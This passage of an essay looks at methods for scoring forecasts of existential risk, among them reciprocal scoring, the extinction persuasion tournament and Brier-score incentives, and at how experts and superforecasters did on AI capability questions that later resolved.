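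They tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would be known at the end of that month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. In the first, the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100. In the second, the prizes would go to those who came closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the third, five people would win by lottery.

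| What participants could win a prize for | Median error, relative to the lottery group's average | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the outcome | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

The errors are in standard deviations, and lower is better. The lottery group's median is below its average because a few very bad forecasts raised the average. Participants who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate as those who tried to match the outcome, and clearly more accurate than the lottery group, which had no incentive. On a second measure, which also covered how well participants judged their own uncertainty, those matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than those matching the outcome, but again better than the lottery group.

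This is good evidence that the reward makes people try harder, but the test differs from a forecast of extinction. The 17 superforecasters were themselves competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the participants were trying to match answers that were tied to the facts. In a forecast of extinction, the target group's answers would not be tied to the facts in this way. Its members would be guessing what another group thinks, and that group would be guessing about them.

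A second study came closer to this situation. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody could observe what would have happened under policies the government did not adopt. The teams reached similar rankings, which Karger and colleagues say still looked sensible in hindsight. But the forecasters could draw on studies of earlier epidemics and months of data about this one, and there is nothing comparable for AI takeovers.

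Reciprocal scoring penalizes joke answers and gives people a reason to learn about the subject. But it makes herding worse, because the easiest way to win may be to guess the conventional view. Kauk's language models would score very well. If nearly all their answers are about 10 per cent, each is close to the median of the rest, whether or not any of them reflects reasoning about the danger.

### What happened in the tournament

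*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because the feedback comes too slowly. It recommended also scoring people on how well they predict others' judgments. The organisers of the persuasion tournament tried this by asking participants to predict each other's forecasts as well as give their own. They also tested bonus payments for people who both predicted well and wrote persuasive explanations.

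Keeping the two answers separate lets a participant who believes the risk is 20 per cent write 20 for her own view and 2 for everyone else's, instead of having to write 6.5. But her own forecast of extinction again earns no direct reward.

*The extinction tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, recounts that the organisers hoped debate and prizes would bring the experts and superforecasters together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion. Several participants later blamed the format, writing that replies could take more than a week, many explanations were hasty, and their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Whatever the reason, the failure to converge is a problem for reciprocal scoring on this subject, since the method relies on careful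 people expecting to reach the same answer.

The participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. A simpler explanation than better judgement is that they assumed others thought as they did, and their own views were typical. Suppose the typical participant puts the risk at 1 per cent. A forecaster who also believes 1 per cent, and assumes that others agree with her, predicts them perfectly without any insight. A forecaster who believes 30 per cent, and even partly assumes that others agree, will guess too high. The 2025 paper found that people who strongly believed in AI risk did overestimate other participants' long-range forecasts of it, though they could still be right about the risk itself.

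### Questions that do resolve

Another way to judge forecasters is to look at their record on questions with known answers. Public websites do this without money at stake. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that its leaderboards rank people by how much more accurate they are than the crowd. The main incentive is reputation, which works well for elections and economic statistics.

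Scoring forecasts against outcomes fails for extinction itself. Under a common scoring rule, the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If she gives extinction by 2030 a 20 per cent chance and humanity survives, her penalty is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. If she says zero, she has no penalty. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score either forecast. A forecaster who cares only about her ranking should therefore answer zero, whatever she believes. Low forecasts of extinction on websites such as Metaculus are weak evidence that their users think the risk is low.

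The alternative is to use forecasters' accuracy on other questions to judge whose extinction forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute could begin to test this once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 covered AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than the educated public, but the average individual expert or superforecaster did not beat a simple forecast that nothing would change.

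Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
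| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters, who saw less danger of extinction, were further from the truth on all four questions. That is a reason to give their long-range AI forecasts less weight than their reputation suggests. But four questions are few, and all concern what AI can do. A forecaster could underestimate AI at mathematics and still be right that people will be able to control it. Both groups were also too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon capture, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters.

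Across all 38 questions, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the least accurate quarter. There is little evidence from outside the tournament. One reader of the institute's announcement observed that several forecasters with outstanding results in a 2023 contest, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the typical superforecaster. He acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he agreed with them.

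Scores on nearer questions discourage insincerity and careless herding on those questions, where a forecaster who copies a mistaken crowd loses points. They also show which forecasters know a lot about the near future. These benefits don't automatically extend to an extinction forecast, which the same person can still give for effect, copy from a friend or make up. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts over long periods but not over short ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views when nobody is likely to prove them wrong. Sincere forecasters would also show this pattern if they thought AI would be harmless for some years and then become very dangerous.

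More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. If he has, that will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, and if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91). The extinction forecasts are even harder to tell apart. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent over the experts' 3 per cent by about 1.03 to one.
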